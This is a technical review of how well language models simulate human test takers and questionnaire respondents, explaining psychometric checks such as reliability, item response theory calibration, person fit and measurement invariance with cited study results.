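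High scores reduce the spread by themselves. If every respondent has a 97% chance of answering each of 30 items correctly, chance alone gives the totals a standard deviation of about 0.9, compared with 5.9 in the live reading test. This ceiling effect also helps to explain why stronger models often make worse simulated test takers. But there must be a second cause of low spread, because a model can have too little even when its mean is right. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, ran six models 150 times each on 20 college algebra questions and placed the results on an ability scale. GPT-4 and the human sample both averaged 0.00, but GPT-4's standard deviation was 0.31, compared with 0.98 for people.

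That cause seems to be the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, answered 42 in 78% of calls. The paper also tests the OLMo-2 family, which has a released version from every stage of training, and measures the distance between the requested distribution and the one the model produced, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after the three later stages. In another family, extra training on text other than instructions did not have this effect, which suggests that instruction training in particular is responsible.

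The preferences of the people who rate answers during training may partly explain the collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer conventional responses even among equally correct ones, so a model trained on their ratings learns to give the typical answer. The same paper shows that the collapse is not inevitable, since some models are too diverse on some datasets and further fine-tuning can correct the diversity in either direction. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites findings that frontier models still show the same collapse.

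### A hundred runs are not a hundred people

Statistical formulas for a sample of 100 people assume that the researcher drew each person independently from a population. A hundred runs of one model use the same weights and usually the same prompt, so they mostly repeat one respondent's strengths and gaps. In Buhl's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 each gave consistent answers across their 100 runs, so each model's results are closer to those of one test taker than of 100.

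Personas add less spread to a model's answers than one might expect. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 combinations of a persona and a survey question, 50 times each, and in 57% of the combinations it gave the same answer every time. A real person would often repeat an answer too, but each of these personas listed only six demographic attributes and so fits many people, who would probably not all answer alike.

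More runs give a more precise estimate of the model's average, which can differ from the human average. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a question that 40% of people and 60% of simulated respondents get right. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include the true 40%, but from about 18 answers on it is too narrow to include it.

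They use this to measure a model's quality. On questions with known human answers, they find the largest number of simulated answers at which the deliberately widened interval still contains the human average as often as it should. After adjusting for the widening, they interpret the result as the number of real people the model is equivalent to. For opinion questions, the best of eight models, GPT-4o, was equivalent to about 58 people. For school mathematics, no model was equivalent to much more than 20. These models are fairly old and the values depend on the prompts, but a study that reports thousands of simulated respondents may contain no more information about people than a small pilot.

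### How low spread distorts reliability and item-total correlations

Reliability falls when respondents' true scores are more alike, even if each respondent answers as consistently as before. In the live reading test, the total scores have a variance of 34.9 and alpha is 0.84, which implies a true-score variance of about 29.3 and an error variance of about 5.6. If simulated test takers had the same error variance but half the standard deviation in true scores, their true-score variance would be 7.3 and reliability would drop to 7.3/(7.3 + 5.6), or 0.57. An exaggerated spread raises reliability. With an error variance of 5.6, scenario 1's standard deviation of 11 should give a reliability of about 0.95, close to the reported alpha of 0.97. A developer who chose the simulation with the highest reliability would therefore choose scenario 1, the least realistic of the four.

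Repeated runs of a single model are the extreme case. If the model has a fixed chance of success on each of 60 items, and its answers to different items are independent, the runs differ only by luck. The variance of the total scores then equals the sum of the item variances, so KR-20 is about zero.

The item-total correlations are still above zero because every item is part of the total. If all 60 items have the same variance, each correlation is 1/√60, or about 0.13, whatever the item measures. If the variances differ, items that the model gets right about half the time have the highest correlations. A researcher could mistake these differences for differences in item quality. If every run is identical, the totals have no variance and the correlations are undefined. So it is not surprising that none of Buhl's models predicted the fellows' item-total correlations.

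Correlating each item with the total of the other items removes the artifact. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 793 reading items from Cambridge English tests. The study ran 42 models with four prompts each, one without a role and three that asked for a test taker of low, medium or high proficiency. Discrimination values computed from a single model's four prompts had an average correlation of −0.006 with the human values. The prompts hardly changed the scores. On average, simulated high-proficiency test takers scored 0.56 percentage points higher than low-proficiency ones.

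Pooling all 42 models raised the correlation with human item discrimination to 0.231. Liu and colleagues also got closer to the human spread of ability by mixing models. But that spread comes from differences between strong and weak models, and Chen and colleagues warn that these are not the differences between strong and weak readers. Across 502 items, the pool predicted fairly well which wrong answers people would choose (correlation 0.315), but was much worse at predicting whether a given wrong answer attracts mainly weak readers (0.086).

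## Item response theory checks of ability and item difficulty

Item response theory separates the difficulty of an item from the ability of the group, so it should let researchers check whether simulated respondents are as able as people and whether the same items are hard for both. To do this, researchers calibrate the test by collecting answers, choosing a model such as the three-parameter logistic, and using a program to find the abilities and item parameters that make those answers most probable. Test developers do this routinely, but calibrating people and simulated respondents separately and then comparing the results can be misleading.

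### Two calibrations, two scales

The model's predictions depend on ability and difficulty only through the product a(θ − b). Suppose someone doubles every ability and difficulty, adds 3 to each, and halves every discrimination:

(a/2) × ((2θ + 3) − (2b + 3)) = a(θ − b)

Different sets of ability and difficulty values can give the same predicted probabilities, so no amount of data can show which set is right. The program has to choose a zero and a unit for the scale, usually by setting the group's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

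Now suppose a simulated group is far more able than people and far less varied, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the human scale. If a researcher calibrates it separately, the differences move into the item parameters:

| | People | Simulated group, human scale | Simulated group, own calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ability | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of ability | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
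| Difficulty of three items | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | −6, −4, −2 |
| Discrimination | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Comparing the first column with the last, the researcher would see identical ability distributions and perfectly correlated difficulties. (If the program instead fixes every discrimination at 1, as some one-parameter programs do, the difference in spread stays visible but the difference in level can still vanish.)

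The remedy is to link the scales, most simply by anchoring. The researcher calibrates the items on human answers, holds those item parameters fixed, and uses them to estimate the abilities of the simulated respondents. This puts both groups on one scale, but the ability estimates are meaningful only if measurement invariance holds.

Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, provide a real example of the trap. In their data, 6,245 Korean adults had answered 14 survey questions on digital skills, such as sending files or scanning for malware, on a four-point scale. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b answered the same questions as 1,300 personas with the same mix of age, education, region and sex. The simulated answers looked sound when calibrated separately, with the two lowest answer categories merged because the model hardly used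 the bottom one. As in the human data, no item fitted badly by the study's main criterion. Cronbach's alpha was about 0.94 for both the computer and the mobile questions, close to the human values.

On the human scale, the simulated respondents' average computer skill was 2.4 logits too high, and its standard deviation was 0.62 times the human one. A logit is the unit of the ability scale. In the one-parameter model, each extra logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, so 2.4 logits multiply them by about 11. On a rating scale, these are the odds of choosing a category over the one below it. About 14% of the adults answered "not at all" to every computer question, but none of the simulated respondents did. Missing information in the personas does not fully explain this difference. Song and Hong told the model that 25 of the personas had not used the internet in the past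 month, and none of those 25 answered "not at all" to every question, compared with 69% of the adults who reported the same. Testing a chatbot on these simulated users would therefore leave out the people least able to use it.

### Right order, wrong values

Researchers compare difficulties in two main ways. A rank correlation measures whether the items come in the same order from easy to hard. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures how far apart the values are:

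RMSE = √(average of (simulated difficulty − human difficulty)²)

In the invented example, the item difficulties estimated from the simulated group alone have a rank correlation of 1 with the human difficulties and an RMSE of about 4.1. The items are no easier for a simulated respondent than for a person of the same ability, and the error comes entirely from the simulated group being too able and too uniform. A large RMSE between separate calibrations therefore does not show whether the respondents or the items differ.

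Zhou and colleagues cite the algebra study by Liu and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5's item difficulties had a high rank correlation with the human ones (0.87) but an RMSE of 1.90 on items whose difficulties ran only from −2 to 2. If the items were spread evenly over that range, giving every item a difficulty of 0 would have produced an RMSE of about 1.2.

In *Psychometric Alignment*, He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced an early and influential measure based on correlation alone. They calibrated the one-parameter model separately on human and model answers, and defined "psychometric alignment" as the Pearson correlation between the two sets of item difficulties. They used the answers of 150 pupils to 50 mathematics questions to show why comparing scores is not enough. When they shuffled each pupil's right and wrong answers among the questions, every pupil's total stayed the same,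 so the score distribution did not change, but the correlation between the original and shuffled difficulties was 0.07.

He-Yueya and colleagues also tested the measure on artificial data. Two groups with the same ability distribution had an alignment of 0.954. When the second group was one standard deviation weaker and half as varied, alignment was still 0.945. They count this as robustness, which is fair if the goal is to compare items. It is a serious weakness for judging simulated people, because the two most common faults of simulated test takers are excessive ability and too little variation.

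The language models tested are now old, and they did poorly even on this lenient measure. On the mathematics questions, separate samples of real pupils had an alignment of 0.93 with the target group, while the best persona prompt reached 0.58 and GPT-4 only 0.20. In one condition, GPT-3.5's answers to a vocabulary test varied so little that the researchers could not fit an item response model to them.

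### Placing models among real test takers

Two studies avoid a separate calibration by using existing statistics from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government program that tests many school pupils and publishes some of its questions with the results.

Säuberli and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models, without assigning them personas, on 549 NAEP questions in reading, US history and economics and 504 reading questions from Cambridge English exams. For each four-option question, they recorded the probability of each answer letter, averaged over four orderings of the options, and treated these probabilities as a group's distribution of answers.

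Large models put nearly all the probability on one option, while real groups are divided. Säuberli and colleagues corrected for this with temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a model might give one option 97% and the other three 1% each. With T = 3, these become about 60% and 13%. They chose the best temperature for each model and group of questions using the same human answers they then compared the models with, so their results are a best case.

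Only a few very large models came significantly closer to the human answer distributions than a simple baseline, and only on the Cambridge questions at level B1 (intermediate). The baseline gives the correct option the same probability on every question in a group and divides the rest equally among the wrong options, so it contains no information about which questions are hard or which wrong answers are tempting. Temperature scaling can give a model a realistic amount of uncertainty overall, but it does not put that uncertainty on the right questions.

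The correlations between a model's probability of a correct answer and the share of people who answered correctly were modest, and were highest for the B1 questions, at 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. In a second analysis, the researchers treated each model as a single pupil of average ability (θ = 0) and used NAEP's published item parameters to calculate that pupil's chance of answering each question correctly. The share of real pupils who got a question right correlated almost perfectly with these predictions. The models' probabilities mostly correlated weakly with them, and on some fourth-grade history questions the correlations were significantly negative, meaning that the models tended to be more confident on the questions that pupils found harder.

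In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) used 489 NAEP questions to place 11 models on an ability scale for pupils. They estimated each question's difficulty as b = ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of pupils who got it right, so a question that 70% answer correctly has a difficulty of about −0.85. They set the average pupil's ability at 0, assumed a standard deviation of 1, and converted each model's estimated ability into a percentile. The table shows results for five of the models, first with a plain prompt and then with an instruction to act as an average pupil in the grade.

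| Model | Mathematics, grade 4 | Mathematics, grade 8 | Reading, grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 → 97.6 | 98.9 → 98.0 | 99.9 → 99.9 |
| o3-mini | 98.9 → 98.3 | 98.5 → 99.5 | 99.3 → 99.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 → 44.7 | 70.8 → 11.7 | 99.7 → 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6 → 18.5 | 99.3 → 22.5 | 98.2 → 5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.7 → 58.9 | 43.5 → 49.0 | 94.3 → 67.9 |

The instruction barely affected the strongest models but affected Qwen2.5 7B far too much, moving it from the top of the range to near the bottom. No combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil in every grade and subject.

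The exact percentiles depend on the assumed standard deviation of pupils' ability, because the share of correct answers on each question does not show how much pupils differ. An AI model 2 logits above the average is at the 98th percentile if the standard deviation is 1, but at the 84th if it is 2. The one-parameter model also gives everyone with the same total score the same ability estimate, so an AI model at the 50th percentile may still miss quite different questions from an average pupil.

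### Making simulated test takers fail on the right items

Researchers have tried to solve both problems by giving simulated test takers a realistic range of abilities and making the weaker ones fail on the items that real people find hard. The simplest approach is to give each simulated test taker an ability label. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Take Out Your Calculators*, where they built simulated classrooms for 631 NAEP mathematics questions. The labels were NAEP's own achievement levels. In a classroom of 300, the model played 75 "below basic" pupils, 105 "basic", 75 "proficient" and 45 "advanced".

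The share of simulated pupils who answered a question correctly correlated with the share of real pupils who did at 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Acquaye and colleagues got these results, their best, by averaging three of Google's Gemma models, which they had picked out of ten for their performance, so the correlations are probably slightly too high. Averaging all ten models gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.74. Asking models directly what percentage of pupils would get a question right gave correlations close to zero, so the role-play clearly helped.

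The correlations are based on raw success rates, but Acquaye and colleagues also fitted a one-parameter item response theory model to the simulated answers and checked whether its difficulty estimates separated questions that pupils find easy from those they find hard. For the Gemma models, the AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They did not report how far the simulated values were from the real ones, so the study provides good evidence about the order of the questions but little about the level of the simulated pupils.

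Models that were worse at mathematics tended to simulate pupils better. Gemma 2 9B, which solves 72% of the questions itself, had correlations of 0.61 to 0.74, while Llama 3 8B, which solves 81%, reached only 0.42 to 0.44. Giving the simulated pupils varied first names also helped, though the researchers could not establish why. In grade 4, with classrooms of 50, it raised the correlation from 0.62 to 0.72.

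The simulated pupils often missed the same questions as real pupils but chose different wrong answers. Their most common wrong answer matched that of real pupils on only 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Picking a wrong option at random would match about 25% to 33% of the time, since each question has three or four wrong options. This is worrying for safety evaluations, because what a user says to a chatbot depends on what the user mistakenly believes, not only on whether the user is mistaken.

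A second approach is to train a model to perform at a given ability. In *SMART*, Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) worked with written answers to 49 reading questions and 50 Java programming problems. They first estimated each student's ability from real, scored answers, then fine-tuned small Llama models to write a student's answer from the question and the ability value. Next, they trained the models on pairs of real answers to the same question. The models learned to prefer the answer that a student of the given ability had written over one whose score was clearly less likely for that student under the item response model. Finally, they generated thousands of answers to new questions, had another model score them, and used the scores to estimate the questions' difficulty.

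The table gives results for the larger of the two models. "Follows ability" is the rank correlation between the ability in the prompt and the score of the generated answer.

| | Reading: follows ability | Reading: difficulty correlation | Java: follows ability | Java: difficulty correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.02 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Training on real answers | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
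| Full SMART training | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

The full training made simulated students follow their assigned ability much better, but it barely changed the accuracy of the difficulty estimates. On the Java problems the correlation fell slightly, but a difference that small means little with so few items. With prompting alone (first row), a "strong" simulated student scored no better than a "weak" one, yet the estimated reading difficulties correlated at 0.34 with the real ones. A simulation can therefore capture some information about item difficulty even when its individual students don't perform at their assigned ability.

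Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that some generated answers are degenerate, for example repeating the passage, and that this limits the method's use as a general student simulator.

The skill profiles in Zhou and colleagues' fractions study are part of a method called Cognitive Diagnostic Profiling, which needs no training and describes ability in more detail than a label or a number can. It has six steps:

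1. Break the ability into separate skills, such as borrowing from a whole number.
2. Represent each simulated student as a list of skills that are mastered or not.
3. Turn the profile into sentences that say what the student can and cannot do.
4. Decide how many simulated students get each profile, either at random or in proportions that match a population.
5. Have the model produce answers to all the items for each student.
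6. Analyze the answers with standard psychometric models.

The study compared 536 simulated students with the 536 real pupils who took the 15-item test. Each cell below gives the rank correlation of the one-parameter difficulties, then the RMSE.

| Model | No profile | Random profiles | Population proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (Thinking) | 0.24, 6.31 | 0.86, 1.30 | 0.90, 0.90 |
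| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Thinking) | 0.66, 3.96 | 0.83, 1.40 | 0.89, 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (Thinking) | 0.08, 5.95 | 0.70, 1.07 | 0.75, 1.67 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.54, 4.50 | 0.42, 4.56 | 0.48, 3.78 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.40, 4.46 | 0.74, 3.38 | 0.73, 3.50 |

Gemini 3.0 Flash improved the most. Zhou and colleagues also placed the simulated students on the human ability scale, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Flash's students averaged 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.22 without profiles, and −0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.91 with random profiles. A high rank correlation can accompany large errors. With random profiles, Mistral Small ranked the items slightly better than DeepSeek did, but its RMSE was three times as large. Qwen's simulated students reached only about the average human level even when the profile listed every skill as mastered.

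The last column of the table is an upper bound because Zhou and colleagues took the population proportions from a statistical model of the same 536 pupils whose results they were trying to reproduce. A test developer who already had those results would not need the simulation. The random profiles are a fairer test of how the method would perform on new items. With those profiles, the best rank correlation across the 15 items was 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.95. The items have also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training.

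The prompt describes the model as an experienced mathematics teacher and asks it to predict exactly what a particular student would write, rather than to play the student. This is a sensible way to avoid making the model act as if it didn't know fractions, but predicting a pupil's answers to 15 sums is a rather different task from taking part in a conversation, as a simulated user must.

### Answer patterns that are too tidy

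Ability estimates and item difficulties summarize many answers. Person-fit statistics measure how probable one respondent's whole pattern of answers is, given that respondent's ability. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains that testers use these statistics to detect fraud in exams and careless answers in surveys.

Suppose a test has four items with difficulties of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Under the one-parameter model, a person with θ = 0 has chances of 82%, 62%, 38% and 18% of answering them correctly. The probability of getting the two easy items right and the two hard ones wrong is 0.26. The probability of the reverse pattern is 0.005, about 55 times lower. Both patterns give a total score of 2 and the same ability estimate.

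The most popular person-fit statistic, l_z, puts this on a standard scale:

l_z = (log-probability of the pattern − its expected value) / its standard deviation

In the example, l_z is about +1.0 for the first pattern and −3.5 for the second. Testers usually look for large negative values, which mean the pattern is improbable. A simpler alternative is to count Guttman errors, which are pairs of items where the respondent gets the harder one right and the easier one wrong. The first pattern has none and the second has four.

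In practice, researchers estimate ability from the same answers they are checking. *Simplicity Above Elegance* notes that l_z then no longer follows the standard normal distribution that some users had assumed. Researchers can correct l_z or compare its values directly with those of real respondents.

*The Average Patient* (2026) applies the second approach to language models that play psychiatric patients. It finds that the simulated patients answer too consistently, so their response patterns fit the item response model better than those of real people do. Some real people also answer this consistently, so one such pattern is not unusual, but a whole group of them is suspicious. The difference does not appear in the distribution of total scores.

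Song and Hong found the same tendency at the item level. They used infit, which compares the gaps between observed and predicted answers with the gaps expected under the model. A value of 1 is normal, and a low value means the answers are too predictable. On the human scale, 12 of the 14 items had infit values between 0.45 and 0.68 for the simulated respondents, compared with 0.80 to 1.27 across all items for people. When the researchers calibrated the simulated answers separately, the low values disappeared because the estimated item difficulties moved further apart to account for the extra consistency.

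Checking person fit therefore also requires item parameters estimated from human responses. In the earlier invented test, where the order of item difficulty for simulated respondents was the reverse of the order for people, every simulated response pattern would look normal on the simulated group's own scale, but any simulated respondent with a total of 1, 2 or 3 would have the least probable pattern for that total on the human scale.

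### Piloting questions is easier than replacing people

The best of these methods are already useful for piloting test items. A rank correlation of around 0.8 is high enough for a developer with hundreds of new questions to discard some that are obviously too easy and choose which ones to try on people first. The human trial will catch mistakes made at this stage, but without it they can be serious. Song and Hong show that a developer who relied on their simulated answers would have merged the two lowest answer categories and added only harder questions. Merging those categories in the human data would have nearly doubled the share of adults with the lowest possible score on the computer questions.

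Using the same simulation in place of a chatbot's users requires much more than using it to estimate item difficulty. An item's difficulty is an average over a population, so errors about individuals can cancel out, as they did in the SMART study when the prompted ability had no effect. A conversation has only one simulated user, and each error in the simulation influences what the chatbot says next. Zhou and colleagues checked whether simulated students follow their profiles, and they describe this check as necessary but not sufficient for using the simulations as substitutes for people. Even with perfect item difficulties, a developer could only estimate how many users are likely to hold a mistaken belief about a medicine, not how they would act on it in a conversation.

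## Questionnaire studies of structure, bias and prediction

A statement such as "I worry a lot" has no right answer, unlike a question about fractions, where researchers can see when a simulated pupil is too able. One person may strongly agree and another strongly disagree, both accurately, so no single answer from a simulated respondent counts as a mistake. Researchers therefore study how the answers relate to each other, to the respondent's background and to outcomes such as performance at work. For example, people who worry a lot also tend to say that they are tense. A simulated group in which worry and tension were unrelated would not resemble people, even if its average answers to both items matched those of real people.

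### Factor structure

Psychologists summarize these relationships with factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many items by a few unobserved factors, each standing for a trait. Sühr and colleagues give the equation for an item that measures one trait:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + residual

The intercept is the average answer of someone whose trait level is 0. The loading is how much the answer rises with each unit of the trait, and the residual is everything else that influences the answer. The factor structure is which items load on which factors, and how strongly. When all the variables are standardized, the correlation between two items that share only this factor is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56.

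Exploratory factor analysis searches the data for such a pattern, while confirmatory factor analysis tests a pattern specified in advance. The comparative fit index (CFI) is a common measure of fit and equals 1 for a perfect fit. Researchers usually accept values of at least 0.90 and consider 0.95 good.

Factor structure is computed from correlations, which don't depend on the average level of the answers, so a simulated group can have the human factor structure and still score much higher or lower on depression than the people it represents.

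### Measurement invariance and items that function differently

Researchers test measurement invariance by fitting the factor model to both groups at once and requiring more and more of it to be equal.

| Step | What must be equal in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The general pattern |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How much each group varies on the trait |
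| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average trait levels |
| Residual | The variances of the residuals as well | Raw questionnaire scores |

Each added requirement makes the fit worse. A common rule is to accept a requirement if adding it lowers the CFI by no more than 0.010.

When invariance fails, researchers want to know which items are responsible. An item shows differential item functioning if people with the same trait level tend to answer it differently depending on their group. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies this idea to people and chatbots. It stresses that a difference in average answers is not enough to show differential item functioning, because one group may have more of the trait.

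Here is an invented example with two items from a depression questionnaire, each scored from 0 to 3. The cells give average answers.

| Level of depression | Crying: people | Crying: simulated | Poor sleep: people | Poor sleep: simulated | Sum, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (low) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 0 (average) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 1 (high) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.8 |

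At every level of depression, the simulated respondents report more crying and less trouble sleeping than people do. The loadings are 0.5 in both groups, so metric invariance holds, but the intercepts differ, so scalar invariance fails. Comparing the two groups' total scores or factor structures would not reveal the problem.

Researchers have to estimate the level of depression from the other items or, as in matched-total comparisons of clinical questionnaires, from the total score. An analysis of differential item functioning therefore finds only the items that are out of line with the rest. If simulated respondents rated every symptom half a point too high, their estimated depression would rise to match, and no item would stand out.

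### Questionnaires developed on simulated people

Some of the best evidence for simulated respondents comes from Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*. In four preregistered studies, they had GPT-4o mini answer questionnaires as about 300 UK adults. They gave the model each person's age and gender, and in three of the studies also ethnicity. They compared its answers with those of human samples of similar size.

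The first two studies used existing questionnaires. In the other two, the researchers used simulated answers to choose the items and find the factors of a new questionnaire before giving it to people. This is a harder test because the human data did not yet exist when they settled on the structure.

The table reports fit as CFI values. The second column shows how well the intended structure fitted the simulated answers (first two rows) or the human answers (last two rows). The next four columns show the fit at each step of the invariance test.

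| Questionnaire | Intended structure | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Residual | Highest step passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing climate change, 15 items | 0.827 | 0.894 | 0.853 | 0.762 | 0.000 | None |
| Confidence with computers, 25 items | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.937 | 0.906 | 0.819 | Configural, metric in part |
| Shame and guilt about using AI, 9 items | 0.963 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.961 | 0.000 | Scalar |
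| Anxiety about AI, 13 items | 0.943 | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.390 | Scalar |

The intended structure fitted in three of the four studies. Cipriani and colleagues report "consistent configural and metric invariance", which is too generous, since the climate questionnaire failed the configural step and the computer questionnaire only partly passed the metric step. The shame and guilt questionnaire also slightly exceeded the allowed drop in fit at the scalar step. Still, factors found in simulated answers held up in human answers twice, which is useful to anyone developing a questionnaire.

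It is less clear how much we can learn about the simulated people from this result. Statements about shame are closer in meaning to one another than to statements about guilt, so a model could group them by meaning alone, without any information about how people differ. Cipriani and colleagues similarly suggest that models may interpret items through a "common semantic denominator".

The variance of the simulated scores differed from the human variance on every subscale in all four studies. In the computer study, each simulated respondent had the age and gender of a particular participant, but simulated and human scores on the same subscale correlated at only 0.20 to 0.34. Every simulated subscale correlated most strongly with human problem solving. The simulated communication score, for instance, correlated at 0.35 with people's problem solving and at 0.30 with their communication. The model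 seems to have estimated a general level of confidence with computers from age and gender and used it for every skill.

### A composite score and its baselines

The most thorough comparison so far is *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026). Šarkauskaitė had surveyed 263 Lithuanian employees in spring 2020 for a master's thesis. The survey had 68 items in 12 subscales, covering attitudes to change at work, engagement with the job, engagement with the changes, and self-rated performance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, profiles of 100 of these employees. The profiles listed facts such as age, education, job role and length of employment, but none of the employees' answers. Each model then filled in the whole questionnaire as each employee.

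Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined five comparisons with the full human sample into a Psychometric Similarity Score:

score = 0.25 × distribution + 0.25 × correlations + 0.20 × reliability + 0.20 × mediation + 0.10 × group differences

Each component can reach 1:

- Distribution is 1 minus the average distance (Jensen-Shannon divergence) between simulated and human answers to each item.
- Correlations measures how similar the pattern of correlations among all 68 items is in the two groups.
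- Reliability is 1 minus the gap in Cronbach's alpha on the questionnaire about attitudes to change.
- Mediation concerns a path in which one variable affects another through a third. Employees with better attitudes to change were more engaged (a coefficient of 0.42), and more engaged employees rated their performance higher (0.39). The indirect effect of attitudes on performance is the product, 0.16. The component is 1 minus the gap between the simulated and human indirect effects divided by 0.5, and cannot fall below 0.
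- Group differences covers 96 comparisons, such as managers against other staff on each subscale. It rewards differences that go in the human direction and are, on average, of human size.

A score of 0.8 means little until one knows what real people would get, and what one could get without a language model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore scored the real answers of the same 100 employees in the same way. They also used a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial respondents in three steps:

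1. From human data, record how common each answer to each item is and how strongly the items go together.
2. For each artificial respondent, draw one random number per item, with the numbers correlated as the items are.
3. Turn each number into an answer so that every answer is as common as it was among people.

They fitted this copula to the other 163 employees, so it used none of the answers from the 100 it replaced.

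| | Score | Distribution | Correlations | Reliability | Mediation | Group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers, same 100 people | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Copula, fitted to the other 163 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| MiniMax-M3 (best model) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (second) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
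| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (lowest) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Each item drawn at random from human answers | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The best model did about as well as the copula, and the other 36 did worse. Averaging all the models' answers gave a score of 0.56, lower than any individual model's, because it removed differences between respondents.

The copula has an advantage over the language models because it was fitted to people's answers to the same questions, and a developer with no human data could not use one. But it does not process the text of the questions and cannot reply to a chatbot. If it can match the best language model, a score of 0.81 is not evidence that the model understands these employees or would talk as they do. A baseline without a language model therefore matters for safety evaluations, even though no evaluator would use it as a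 simulated user.

Luck probably also contributed to the near-perfect mediation score of the best model, MiniMax-M3. The real answers of the 100 employees score only 0.71 on this component, because 100 people are too few to estimate the indirect effect precisely. Drawing each answer at random, which removes any mediation, scores 0.67, so the component hardly distinguishes real people from noise. If MiniMax-M3 had also scored 0.71, its total would have been 0.76. MiniMax-M3 leads the copula by 0.80 to 0.70 when the weights favor mediation and group differences, but the mediation component is a poor reason to prefer it.

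### Spread, prediction and false relationships

The models differed more from people on other checks. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė calculated the standard deviation of each respondent's answers across items, which averaged 0.79 points for simulated respondents and 1.19 for people. The models chose the ends of the scale less often and the midpoint more often than people did. Simulated respondents also differed less from one another. For the typical model, the standard deviation of answers to an engagement item was 0.47 times that of people's answers.

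A simple classifier could therefore tell simulated respondents from people almost perfectly, with a median AUC of 0.99 across the models and never below 0.97, even for MiniMax-M3. The same classifier could not tell respondents generated by a copula from people. A model can thus have a high composite score and still give answers that no real group would give.

The next check was whether simulated data could predict anything about people. The researchers fitted an equation that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement, once with the data of 70% of the employees and once with each model's simulated data. They tested all the equations on the remaining 30%. The measure was

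R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

An equation that predicts the average for everyone scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. The equation based on people scored 0.28. Those based on simulated data averaged −0.14, and 20 of the 37 were negative. This may be partly because the simulated answers were about half a point too low on average, which can shift the predictions even if the relationships are right.

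Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and MiniMax M2.7, predicted as well as the human data did. But the composite score was a poor guide to which models predicted well. Its rank correlation with R² was only 0.21, and MiniMax-M3, the model with the highest composite score, had an R² of −0.24.

The models were better at reproducing the direction of relationships. All but one reproduced the positive indirect effect of attitudes on performance, though the typical estimate was 0.42 instead of 0.16. To check whether the models also produce relationships that do not exist, the researchers tested seven other mediation paths that had no significant indirect effect among the employees. Four of the seven were significant in the pooled simulated data.

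Sample size cannot fully explain the significant paths in the pooled data. Pooling the models creates a much larger sample than 263 people, and a large enough sample makes even tiny effects significant, but single models with only 100 simulated respondents each still typically produced two significant paths out of seven.

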